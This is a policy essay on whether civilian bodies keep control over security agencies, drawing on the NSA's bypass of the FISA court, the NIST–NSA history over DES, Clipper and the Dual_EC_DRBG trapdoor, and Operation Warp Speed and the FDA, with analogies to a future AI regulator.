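*The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005. Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting some international communications, and within days James Robertson, one of the surveillance court's judges, resigned from the court. The administration had already begun moving the interceptions under court orders. The transition took four orders between July 2004 and January 2007, according to the classified version of the review by the Offices of the Inspectors General (2009), which the government partly released in 2015 after a lawsuit by the *Times*. The last presidential authorisation expired on 1 February 2007.

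That spring, another judge declined to renew the order for foreign targets on the same terms, because those terms let the NSA determine probable cause. The administration then went to Congress, which passed the temporary Protect America Act in August 2007 and the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. Section 702 of the second law allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an order for each target. The inspectors general noted that this power over international communications was broader than the one the president had claimed in the part of the programme he acknowledged. The law also protected companies from lawsuits for having helped the NSA.

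### What the programme achieved

Hayden said in 2006 that the programme would almost certainly have located two of the 9/11 hijackers if it had existed before the attacks. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people but could establish little about what it had achieved. Most of the leads the FBI received from it had no connection to terrorism, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme generally played a limited role in the bureau's counterterrorism work. The CIA had no procedure for assessing the results. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center called the information one tool among several. The programme may have contributed to a few successes, but those cases remained classified.

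Secrecy made the programme less useful. The CIA gave access to many senior managers but to too few of the analysts who could have used the information, and FBI agents complained that the leads lacked detail. The reviews show that officials renewed the programme some forty times without systematic evidence of what it was achieving, but they don't establish whether any attack would have succeeded if the NSA had gone to the court.

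### Why the administration went around the court

The NSA's main complaint was that the process was too slow. An ordinary request took four to six weeks from the time the agency sent it to the Justice Department until the data arrived, and an emergency request took between a day and a day and a half. A terrorist could change phones in that time. But much of the delay came before a request reached a judge. NSA intelligence officers, NSA lawyers and Justice Department lawyers each reviewed it, and a senior Pentagon official had to certify it. The attorney general could use the emergency procedure only if he was confident that the court would later agree. More lawyers and fewer reviews would have helped more than faster judges. A longer grace period for applying to the court after an emergency would also have helped, and Congress extended it to seven days in 2008. The need for speed in October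 2001 cannot explain why the NSA was still intercepting communications without court orders in 2006.

The scale of collection was a more serious problem. FISA required separate evidence about each target, which nobody could provide for millions of metadata records. In 1999 the Justice Department had told the NSA that its plan to trace contacts through disguised American phone numbers would be illegal without the court's approval. The 1978 law was also outdated, since it required the NSA to get an order to read the email of a foreigner who had never left Pakistan if the account was with an American webmail company. Improving the court could not have solved this, but Congress could have changed the law. The court might also have allowed more than the administration expected, since it approved bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004 and of phone records in 2006 under existing statutes.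 In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the phone programme had gone beyond what Congress authorised, so the judges may have been too accommodating.

Secrecy helps explain why the administration didn't ask Congress. Soon after the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee sought the NSA's help in drafting an amendment that would let the president order foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court. The NSA's top lawyer asked Gonzales about this on 20 September, but the agency's inspector general found no record of a reply. Anecdotal evidence suggested that officials feared a public debate would expose their methods, although Congress was already amending FISA that October in the USA PATRIOT Act. The fear was reasonable, but it didn't justify keeping the programme from the surveillance court, which met in secret and handled classified evidence every week.

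The administration bypassed the court partly for practical reasons and partly because of a belief that Congress could not limit the president. Goldsmith recalled in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that Addington told him, "We're one bomb away from getting rid of that obnoxious court." Hayden seems to have cared mainly about speed and coverage, and he was mildly surprised when Bush signed the authorisation. He listed gaps in the NSA's powers, and Addington and Yoo argued that the president could fill them on his own authority. The programme probably would not have taken the form it did without Addington and Yoo.

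A better-designed court could therefore have removed some of the delay, but not the theory that the commander in chief could act without its approval. Similarly, even if an AI regulator could act quickly, the president's advisers might still conclude that control of a dangerous model belongs to the commander in chief.

The government still needed private companies' help. Gonzales said Ashcroft's signature mattered partly because it reassured them. A law can make this kind of bypass harder by punishing companies that cooperate without the proper approval. FISA already allowed people to sue over illegal surveillance, but Congress protected the companies from such lawsuits in 2008, which may have taught them that they can safely help next time.

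### Whether the court's survival supports the claim

The president bypassed the court even though it almost always approved the government's requests, so leaders do not always work through a competent civilian body. The case may not be typical, though, because it followed the deadliest terrorist attack in history and became known through leaks. Other bypasses may still be secret, while applications made in the normal way don't become front-page news.

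The court survived and continued to handle ordinary applications throughout. Its existence affected even the officials who were bypassing it. When Addington pointed out that the first authorisation might permit the NSA to collect calls entirely within the United States, Hayden said the agency would not do so, partly because his own standard of evidence would be high enough to get a court order. FISA also gave Mueller and the Justice Department lawyers a specific law to cite when they objected. When Bush gave up the internet metadata programme, an existing court could authorise a replacement.

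This supports a weaker claim, that an existing institution makes a bypass harder to sustain and easier to end. But internet metadata came under a court order only after two years and nine months, and the contents of communications only after more than five years. The court's job also changed. In 1978 Congress had asked it to judge the evidence against each target, but under Section 702 it mainly approved general procedures once a year. An AI regulator might likewise regain its jurisdiction after a crisis, but approve an intelligence agency's rules for testing models instead of making decisions about individual models. On balance, the case counts against the claim that a civilian body would keep control.

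### Section 702 after its expiry

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote certifications each year setting out their procedures. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the court checked whether the procedures were "reasonably designed" to limit collection to people believed to be abroad. The government could then order companies to hand over the communications. These included Americans' messages to foreign targets, and the main dispute has been whether officials should need a warrant to search for those messages. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to The Record.

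That year's renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Before then, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump wanted, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the law only to 30 April. A second extension took it to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Jeffries, Clark and colleagues objected to Pulte's lack of national security experience and refused to support a renewal without significant reforms (*Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin*, 2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

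Collection continued anyway. The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, and they remain valid for a year even without the statute, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

Trump said on 11 June that he might extend Section 702 by executive order. Two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had already asked the administration to draft an order on surveillance if it proved necessary. But a White House official told The Washington Times (2026) that an order could not create new certifications or fill the gaps in intelligence. In 2001, by contrast, the White House thought a presidential signature was enough. Restraint was easy this time, though, because the NSA had nine months of authorised collection left.

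The harder test will come on 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want a renewal before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics are holding out for major reforms. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Without a renewal, the government will generally need an individual order for each target when it collects inside the United States. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the programme affects hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year and that, according to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The court issued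 about 1,000 orders in 2000, and at that rate 200,000 targets would take 200 years. A president would then have much the same practical reasons to bypass the court as Bush had.

### Who decided, who knew and who could object

| | Ordinary orders under the 1978 act | The president's programme | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A judge, for each target | The president, at first on a text by Cheney's lawyer | Two senior officials, with a judge's yearly approval |
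| Who carried it out | The FBI or the NSA, with companies' help | The NSA, with companies' help | The NSA, with companies that had to comply |
| Who saw the information | The agencies, Justice Department lawyers and the judge | Cleared staff, a few lawyers and legislators, and one judge at a time | The agencies, the court and the congressional intelligence committees |
| Who could contest it | The judge, and defendants if prosecutors used the evidence | Until the leak, only the few insiders who knew | The judge, companies and some defendants |

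People outside government have had little success in challenging this surveillance in court. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled the president's programme unlawful in a case brought by journalists, lawyers and scholars who often spoke to people overseas. An appeals court dismissed the case the following year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 on similar grounds in 2013. People facing terrorism charges might have had a better chance, but until mid-2004 none of the Justice Department's terrorism prosecutors knew that the programme existed, so they could not tell defendants if it had been used in their cases.

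## Shared authority over cryptographic standards

In 2006 NIST used its own legal authority to approve a cryptographic standard with a weakness that the NSA had very probably planted, so nobody had to bypass NIST as President Bush had bypassed the surveillance court. NIST had no expert in the relevant mathematics on its staff and took the NSA's word. A civilian body in this position has the legal power to decide but lacks the knowledge to judge the security agency's advice. An AI regulator could likewise keep its legal powers but no longer serve its civilian purpose.

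### How a federal standard reaches everyone

A cryptographic standard sets out how to scramble data, sign a document or make a secret key, so that products from different companies work together. NIST, which now also houses CAISI, writes these standards for unclassified federal systems. Only federal agencies are required to follow them, but companies that sell to the government have to build them in, and they rarely make a second version for other customers. A flaw in a NIST standard can therefore expose a bank or hospital on another continent to attack.

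The NSA's two jobs conflict when it advises on cryptographic standards. Protecting secrets requires encryption that nobody can break, while spying is easier when encryption has flaws that only the NSA knows about. Its advice is the best in the government, but this conflict also makes it the hardest to trust.

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, deals mainly with this conflict and includes separate reports by outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, pointed out that the NSA had repaired flaws in some civilian standards and weakened others. The NSA seems to have both repaired and weakened the first standard the two agencies worked on.

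### The Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, wanted a standard method for encrypting civilian data. It chose a design by IBM and consulted the NSA about it. The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, came out in 1977 with a 56-bit key, compared with 128 bits in IBM's earlier cipher.

The length of the key matters because an attacker can always try every possible key. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1998 a civil-liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Felten, who gives 64 bits as the original proposal, knew of no technical reason for the cut to 56. With a 64-bit key, the same search would have taken 256 times as long, or about 20 months.

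The NSA's influence on another part of the design looks better in hindsight. DES scrambles data with tables called S-boxes, which the designers changed without explaining why. Many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, and found that the S-boxes resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, disclosed in 1994 that his team had known of the method twenty years earlier and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA.

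The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key but had not tampered with the design. This conclusion was probably right, but outsiders could not check it for more than a decade because the reasons for the design were secret.

### Congress gives the job to NIST

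President Reagan's 1984 directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, gave the NSA's director the power to "review and approve all standards" for the security of government computers. It covered sensitive as well as classified information, and the National Bureau of Standards could issue only standards that a steering group of senior officials had approved. The privacy group EPIC later obtained an internal NSA memo stating that the agency had "engineered" the directive, and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

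Congress objected to the NSA, a military intelligence agency, controlling unclassified information. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for standards for sensitive civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the next year. NIST was to draw on the NSA's advice where appropriate. The president could overrule a standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress.

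In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would apply the act. It created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review all new security techniques before they were made public. If the agencies disagreed, either could refer the issue to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could then go to the president. NIST could not act on the issue until it was resolved. Testifying for Congress's auditors, Milton Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that this appeared to give the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. The president could already overrule NIST publicly under the act, but the memorandum also let the NSA delay NIST's work without the public knowing.

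The NSA had a serious argument for reviewing proposed encryption methods before NIST published them. As NSA officials explained to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, an objection after publication comes too late because foreign governments and criminals can already use the method, whether or not NIST adopts it. AI models that anyone can download pose a similar problem.

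But NIST was in a poor position to argue back. OTA's *Information Security and Privacy* (1994) reports that NIST had the equivalent of 17 full-time staff for computer security in 1988 and fewer than 40 in the following years. Other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, funded 30 to 40 per cent of this work after 1990.

Shared authority affected standards for public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open network. The National Bureau of Standards invited designs in 1982 but dropped the project at the NSA's request. When NIST tried again in 1989, its representatives in the working group preferred RSA, a method that could both sign messages and protect secret keys. The standard NIST issued in 1994 used an NSA design that could only sign messages. Most companies ignored it and used RSA.

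NIST and NSA officials told OTA that nobody had ever used the act's procedure for presidential disapproval, and they took this as evidence of a good relationship. The procedure would also have gone unused if NIST gave way before disputes reached that stage.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. It used a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, far stronger than DES. The government would keep a copy of each chip's own key in two halves, one at NIST and the other at the Treasury. Police with a court order could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. NIST made the scheme a federal standard in February 1994, leaving out the classified details.

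Secrecy was a major reason the Clipper chip failed. Because its cipher was classified, cryptographers could not examine it properly, and manufacturers could use it only in expensive tamper-resistant hardware, not in software. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a telephone that American officials could unlock. In June 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could forge the data that police needed to identify the right key, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. Users could therefore keep the strong encryption while preventing police from decrypting their calls.

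NIST was by then storing 17,000 chip keys and expected the whole system to cost about $16 million a year to run. Hardly anyone outside government wanted the product, and software companies and many members of Congress opposed it. Officials abandoned the idea within a few years, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2015.

Buyers stopped Clipper, and NIST's legal independence did not help. They could reject it, as they had rejected the NSA's signature method, because private companies were free to use something else. Companies would not have that freedom under a regulator that can forbid the sale of an AI model, so any bad advice the regulator took from a security agency would do more damage.

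### A generator with a hidden key

The case that most damaged NIST's reputation concerned random numbers. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. They usually get them from a program that starts with a secret number, called its internal state, and uses it to produce a stream of digits that look random. The program changes the state at every step, but anyone who learns the state at one step can calculate all the later digits and any keys made from them.

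Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the NSA proposed, does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own arithmetic. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard contains two public points, P and Q. If the state is *s*, the generator multiplies Q by *s* and outputs most of the result. It also multiplies P by *s* to get the next state.

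If somebody chose P and Q at random, this is reasonably safe. But suppose that whoever supplied the points first picked a secret number *d* and made P equal to *d* times Q. The output reveals *s*Q, and multiplying that by *d* gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

which is the next state. Knowing *d* therefore turns a sample of the output into a prediction of everything that follows. The generator does hold back 16 bits of each result, but that leaves an attacker at most 65,536 possibilities to try, a trivial job for a computer.

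The same trick works on a small scale with remainders after division by 23, using powers in place of multiplication. Suppose Q is 5 and P is 10. The secret link is 3, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and knows the link can find the next state by calculating 17³, which also leaves 14. Anyone could find the link by trial and error with numbers this small, but on the real curve only the person who set it would know it.

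### Why NIST approved it

NIST had several warnings about the generator, which first went through a private standards committee for the financial industry in which both NIST and the NSA took part. In October 2004 NIST staff asked where the generator's points came from. According to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review, they were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. In January 2005 two mathematicians associated with the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described how someone could use such points to recover the generator's state, and how to prevent this.

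Researchers then found that the output was slightly biased. NIST could have fixed this by making the generator hold back more bits, which would also have closed the trapdoor. Holding back 128 bits instead of 16, for instance, would have left an attacker with about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. The NSA maintained that no fix was necessary, and NIST agreed.

NIST published the standard in 2006. The standard let companies generate their own points but recommended the NSA's, and a product had to include the NSA's points to get a government certificate. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible trapdoor at a major cryptography conference. When the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised their finding, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and did not change the standard.

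NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed the generator had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one. Felten attributes the failure partly to overwork and the lack of an elliptic-curve expert. The Defense Department was already using the generator, and the NSA argued that a change would waste that investment. Preneel considers this a very weak argument, because two computers can communicate while using different random number generators.

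In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it removed the generator from a new draft in April 2014.

The reviewers disagreed about what had happened. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately undermined the generator, but he saw many signs of poor procedure. Preneel called NIST negligent and thought there was too little information to say whether it was complicit. Felten's view seems the most convincing, given the leaked programme and the NSA's refusal to explain the points, though nobody outside the agency has produced the secret number.

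More than 50 certified products included the generator, and the security company RSA had made it the default in some of its software. The generator also endangered people the NSA was supposed to protect. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, whose firewalls the US government used, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its software. Researchers showed that an intruder had changed the firewalls' value of Q in 2012. The intruder had probably taken over a trapdoor by changing that value alone.

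### The reforms of 2014 to 2016

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) responded by putting another $6 million into cryptography. It also promised to disclose comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to create an appeals procedure. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid, 2016) set out the final version of the new rules.

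These were sensible changes, but NIST made them itself and could presumably reverse them. Critics could appeal only on the ground that NIST had not followed its procedure, not that a standard was mathematically unsound. The law also still required NIST to consult the NSA, as it had since 2002, though a duty to consult is not necessarily harmful. The 1989 memorandum had given the NSA something close to a veto, but in 2010 the agencies had replaced it with a version that omitted the rule suspending NIST's work during a dispute. NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 mainly because its staff deferred to the NSA, not because they had lost a formal argument.

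### Open competitions

NIST had already used a better process to choose a standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose a replacement for DES. Fifteen teams submitted designs that met the requirements. The teams and other researchers spent two years attacking the designs at public conferences, and NIST cut the field to five in 1999. The NSA advised NIST, but anyone could read the designs and most of the criticism. In October 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a long report explaining its choice. The cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. The NSA later approved AES for top-secret information.

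NIST used a similar process to prepare for quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and elliptic-curve methods. It called for designs in 2016, accepted 69 and published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Outside researchers exposed weak designs before NIST could standardize them. In 2022, one broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour.

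The process did not end suspicion of the NSA. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the agency. He accused NIST of hiding the NSA's involvement and of overstating the strength of one version of Kyber, the winning method for exchanging keys. NIST rejected the charge and called the dispute over Kyber's strength a scientific disagreement. A trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG is unlikely, since Kyber has no fixed points of unexplained origin and generates the corresponding values afresh for each key. NSA influence over NIST's choice among several sound designs is harder to rule out.

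| Standard | Designer | Selection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | IBM, with NSA advice | Public call, secret evaluation | Key too short by the 1990s |
| Clipper (1994) | NSA | Secret design | Very little private use |
| AES (2001) | Two Belgian cryptographers | Open competition | Worldwide use |
| SHA-2 (2002) | NSA | NSA design, then public comment | Worldwide use |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (2006) | NSA | Industry committee, then public comment | NIST withdrew it after the leaks |
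| Post-quantum standards (2024) | International teams | Open competition | Gradually replacing older methods |

The Computer Security Act or its successor was in force for every standard in the table except DES, so the statute cannot explain why some turned out well and others badly. Open competition is a better explanation, though six cases do not prove it. The NSA developed SHA-2, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, without a competition, yet nobody has found a serious weakness in it.

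Outside experts found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST published it, but that was not enough, because NIST did not have to answer them and had no specialist who could press their case internally. In a competition, NIST has to explain its choice to rival teams who know the subject as well as it does. But AES took almost five years and the post-quantum standards almost eight, so a government would have to run this kind of process long before a crisis.

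### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told those who run military and classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went well beyond these statements, since the NSA's guidance does not call any of its listed methods broken.

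The NSA made the urgent call, but it recommended NIST's 2024 standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies endorsed the same standards in a joint statement. President Trump had already ordered agencies in June to protect their most important systems with these standards, by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for signatures. An open civilian process had therefore produced standards that a security agency could use at short notice. It helped that the NSA has clear authority over the networks it was addressing, and that nobody was competing for the job.

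The standards may still need revision. Days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical results, obtained with an AI model, that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Two of the three 2024 standards rely on these lattices. The company had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government, and it saw no practical danger to today's systems. NIST had prepared for such a surprise by choosing a third standard that doesn't rely on lattices and, in 2025, another key-exchange method.

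### Who decided, and who could check

NIST formally decided to adopt Dual_EC_DRBG, but the NSA supplied the points P and Q and persuaded NIST not to make the obvious repair. NIST, the laboratories that certified products and the companies that built them carried out the decision. Only the NSA knew how it had made the points. Even in 2014, the outside reviewers could not read NIST's correspondence with the NSA until the NSA cleared it. Anyone could object to the standard, and several people did, but no independent body had to rule on their objections.

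NIST chose AES, but outsiders did most of the testing. Rival teams saw nearly all the evidence and could contest it before NIST decided. The evidence behind the warning of December 2026 is only partly public. Cryptographers can check Anthropic's published work and the standards themselves, but the companies and agencies have not released the other discoveries. Operators of civilian networks have to decide how fast to replace their encryption without knowing what those discoveries are.

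## Military logistics inside a civilian vaccine programme

When NIST approved a flawed standard in 2006, it had the authority to decide but lacked the expertise. American health agencies knew a great deal about vaccines when Covid arrived in 2020, but they could not buy and distribute hundreds of millions of doses fast enough. The government brought in the Army to help, while a civilian regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), still decided whether each vaccine was fit to use. The FDA's experience is especially relevant because some proposals for licensing AI are modelled on the agency.

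### Two departments in charge

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, although new vaccines usually took years to develop. The secretaries of health and defence co-chaired the programme. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific work as chief adviser. General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply command, managed operations. *COVID-19* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report, lists Perna's post as part of the health department, although he was a serving officer.

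The programme backed six companies that used several technologies, in case some failed. Manufacturers began mass-producing doses before trials had finished, and the government took on much of the financial risk. Pfizer paid for its own research, but the government promised to buy its vaccine if the FDA authorised it.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provided most of the scientific knowledge. Its National Institutes of Health, for example, helped companies find trial sites and volunteers. The Defense Department handled most of the contracts and supplies and put staff inside vaccine factories. These jobs overlapped, since an HHS official led the team assigned to each company but a Defense Department appointee directed all six teams. A July 2020 chart obtained by the health news site STAT listed about 90 leaders of the programme, about 60 of them military officials.

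Private companies, not soldiers, delivered the vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian public health agency, already had a contract with McKesson to distribute childhood vaccines and extended it to Covid vaccines. Pfizer shipped its own doses, and states and pharmacies gave the injections. The FDA's reviewers stayed outside the programme. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine centre, had helped to conceive the programme but withdrew within weeks so that he could judge its products.

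The Defense Department and HHS had committed at least $29.8 billion by the end of September 2021, according to GAO. They had acquired more than 673 million doses of the three authorised vaccines, enough for 373 million people. The Defense Department had 76 officials assigned to the programme that month, while HHS estimated that hundreds of its staff had worked on it. The FDA authorised the first vaccine within seven months of Trump's announcement, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021.

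### Why the health department needed the Army

HHS had too little legal flexibility and too few contracting staff. Ordinary federal contracts must follow a long set of rules, but Congress lets some agencies use "other transaction agreements", whose terms they can negotiate case by case. HHS's emergency preparedness office could use these only for advanced research and development, as GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* explains, while the Defense Department could also use them for prototypes and production. HHS's contracting staff were overwhelmed, and an outside assessment in March 2021 found that their head office had too few people and outdated policies.

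HHS's shortage of experienced buyers was probably a more serious problem than its lack of the Army's contracting power. The Army's first agreement with Pfizer treated 100 million doses as a prototype, which shows how far lawyers could stretch that power. But the Defense Department bought another 200 million doses through ordinary contracts worth $4 billion, and by March 2021 it had not made a single follow-on production agreement for vaccines. Congress could have given HHS the same power in a short amendment, but it could not have supplied hundreds of experienced buyers so quickly.

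The Army awarded its pandemic vaccine agreements quickly. The median time to award was 54 days for six agreements, five of them made by the Army, compared with nearly ten months in an earlier sample of 11 Defense Department prototype agreements. These samples are small, but they suggest that military contracting is not always quick. In 2020 everyone gave vaccines priority, and Congress had relaxed the approval rules. Under the same conditions, a civilian agency with enough staff might have moved just as fast.

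Supply chains were a second reason to involve the military. One vaccine factory waited four to twelve weeks for materials that normally arrived within a week, according to FDAnews' *GAO Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised the expansion of factories, and both departments used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put vaccine orders ahead of other customers' orders, which created shortages elsewhere. The Defense Department's handbook for the programme, which GAO quotes, called the law "not a miracle solution", because the factories that filled vaccine vials also filled other life-saving medicines.

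The programme's planning was weaker than its reputation suggests. When GAO examined the programme's master schedule in 2021, about 41 per cent of the unfinished tasks lacked a necessary link to other tasks. One company's final trial could have started 667 days late without the schedule showing any delay to its vaccine. Daily meetings between officials and companies seem to have made up for some of these gaps. Their success is evidence for having experienced people available full time, whether military or civilian.

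### Contracts the public could not see

The Army placed four of its vaccine agreements through Advanced Technology International (ATI), a private firm that manages groups of companies interested in defence work. In 2016 the Army had made a 20-year agreement with one such group to develop medical products for military personnel, and in 2020 it used that agreement for vaccines for the whole country. ATI issued the Army's request for proposals and collected the replies. Government officials chose the winners, and ATI then signed agreements with them and passed on the money.

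This saved time, but the federal spending database recorded only ATI's name. By March 2021 it showed ATI receiving $7.2 billion for Covid work, about 58 per cent of the money that three departments had committed through flexible Covid agreements. GAO found that ATI kept about 0.12 per cent for its services, or less than $9 million, and that most of the rest went to five companies. Congress also heard later than usual, because the Defense Department could notify it after making a vaccine agreement of this size, instead of at least 30 days before.

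NPR's *How Operation Warp Speed's big vaccine contracts could stay secret* exposed the arrangement in September 2020. NPR had asked HHS for its $1.6 billion contract with Novavax, and HHS replied that it had "no records". A campaign group had obtained some earlier agreements, which weakened or left out the government's usual right to step in if a company that took public money abused its control of a product. Outsiders could not check whether the larger contracts did the same.

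Publicity helped, and by early November HHS had posted several of the contracts made through ATI (NPR, 2020). Novavax disclosed its contract in a filing for investors, but HHS had still not released it, according to a separate NPR (2020) report. None of this involved classified intelligence, and some secrecy about prices may have helped officials negotiate with the next company. But HHS apparently had no copy of a contract for its own programme, which is hard to defend. GAO (2025) still warned that agreements of this kind could reduce oversight of contractors' costs.

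### Two months of safety data

While the Army was buying vaccines, the FDA had to decide how much evidence to require before allowing their use. In an emergency it can authorise a product before full approval. In the summer of 2020 its scientists decided that, before a Covid vaccine was authorised this way, at least half the volunteers in the company's final trial should have been observed for two months or more after their last dose. Marks explained that the most serious side effects often appear in the first several weeks after vaccination, according to The Pantagraph's *White House blocks FDA guidelines would slow virus vaccine approval*. Millions of healthy people would take the vaccine, so even a rare side effect could harm many of them.

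The condition effectively ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election of 3 November. The first volunteers in Pfizer's large trial received a dose on 27 July and another three weeks later. Even they would not complete two months of observation until mid-October, and most volunteers joined later. Trump had said publicly that it would not hurt to have a vaccine before the election.

The FDA told manufacturers informally what it wanted, and in September it sent written guidance to the White House for approval. The chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and other officials objected that the guidance would burden vaccine makers unnecessarily (Zimmer and Weiland, 2020). A senior official said there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the extra requirement, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *White House blocks updated FDA guidelines on vaccine approval*. On 23 September Trump called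 the guidance a political move and said he might not approve it.

The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel, reconstructed the dispute in August 2022. The panel was hostile to Trump, but its account of the main events rests on emails and an interview with Stephen Hahn, whom Trump had appointed to run the FDA. Hahn refused to change the guidance because any change would become public and further damage confidence in the vaccines. After waiting two weeks, the FDA published its two-month condition another way, in an appendix to briefing papers that it posted on 6 October for its outside advisory committee. Hahn told the White House but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance now had approval. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) reported that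 Trump complained on Twitter of "another political hit job".

More than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid every day by mid-November, which was a reasonable argument for moving faster, but the FDA's safety-data requirement probably caused little delay. On 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, and on 20 November, once it had the safety data, it applied for authorisation. The delay could have been longer than those eleven days, because Pfizer might have analysed its results earlier if the FDA had asked for less.

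### Why the FDA prevailed

The law gave the FDA limited protection. Congress had given the power of emergency authorisation to the health secretary, who delegated it to the FDA and could presumably have taken it back. During the dispute, the secretary, Alex Azar, withdrew the FDA's power to sign new regulations, though this did not affect its authorisations. The statute required only reasonable grounds to believe that a vaccine may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The request for two months of safety data came from FDA guidance, which was not binding. The FDA's main legal advantage was that somebody had to sign the authorisation, and taking that job away from its scientists just before an election would have been conspicuous.

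The FDA had the same legal powers only weeks earlier, when it gave way to Trump. He wanted it to authorise convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered from Covid, but officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence was too weak. The FDA authorised it on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. At a press conference, Hahn claimed that the treatment would save 35 of every 100 patients. He had confused a relative reduction in deaths with an absolute one. If 10 patients in 100 would otherwise die, a 35 per cent reduction saves three or four of them. Hahn apologised publicly the next day without clearing his statement with the administration.

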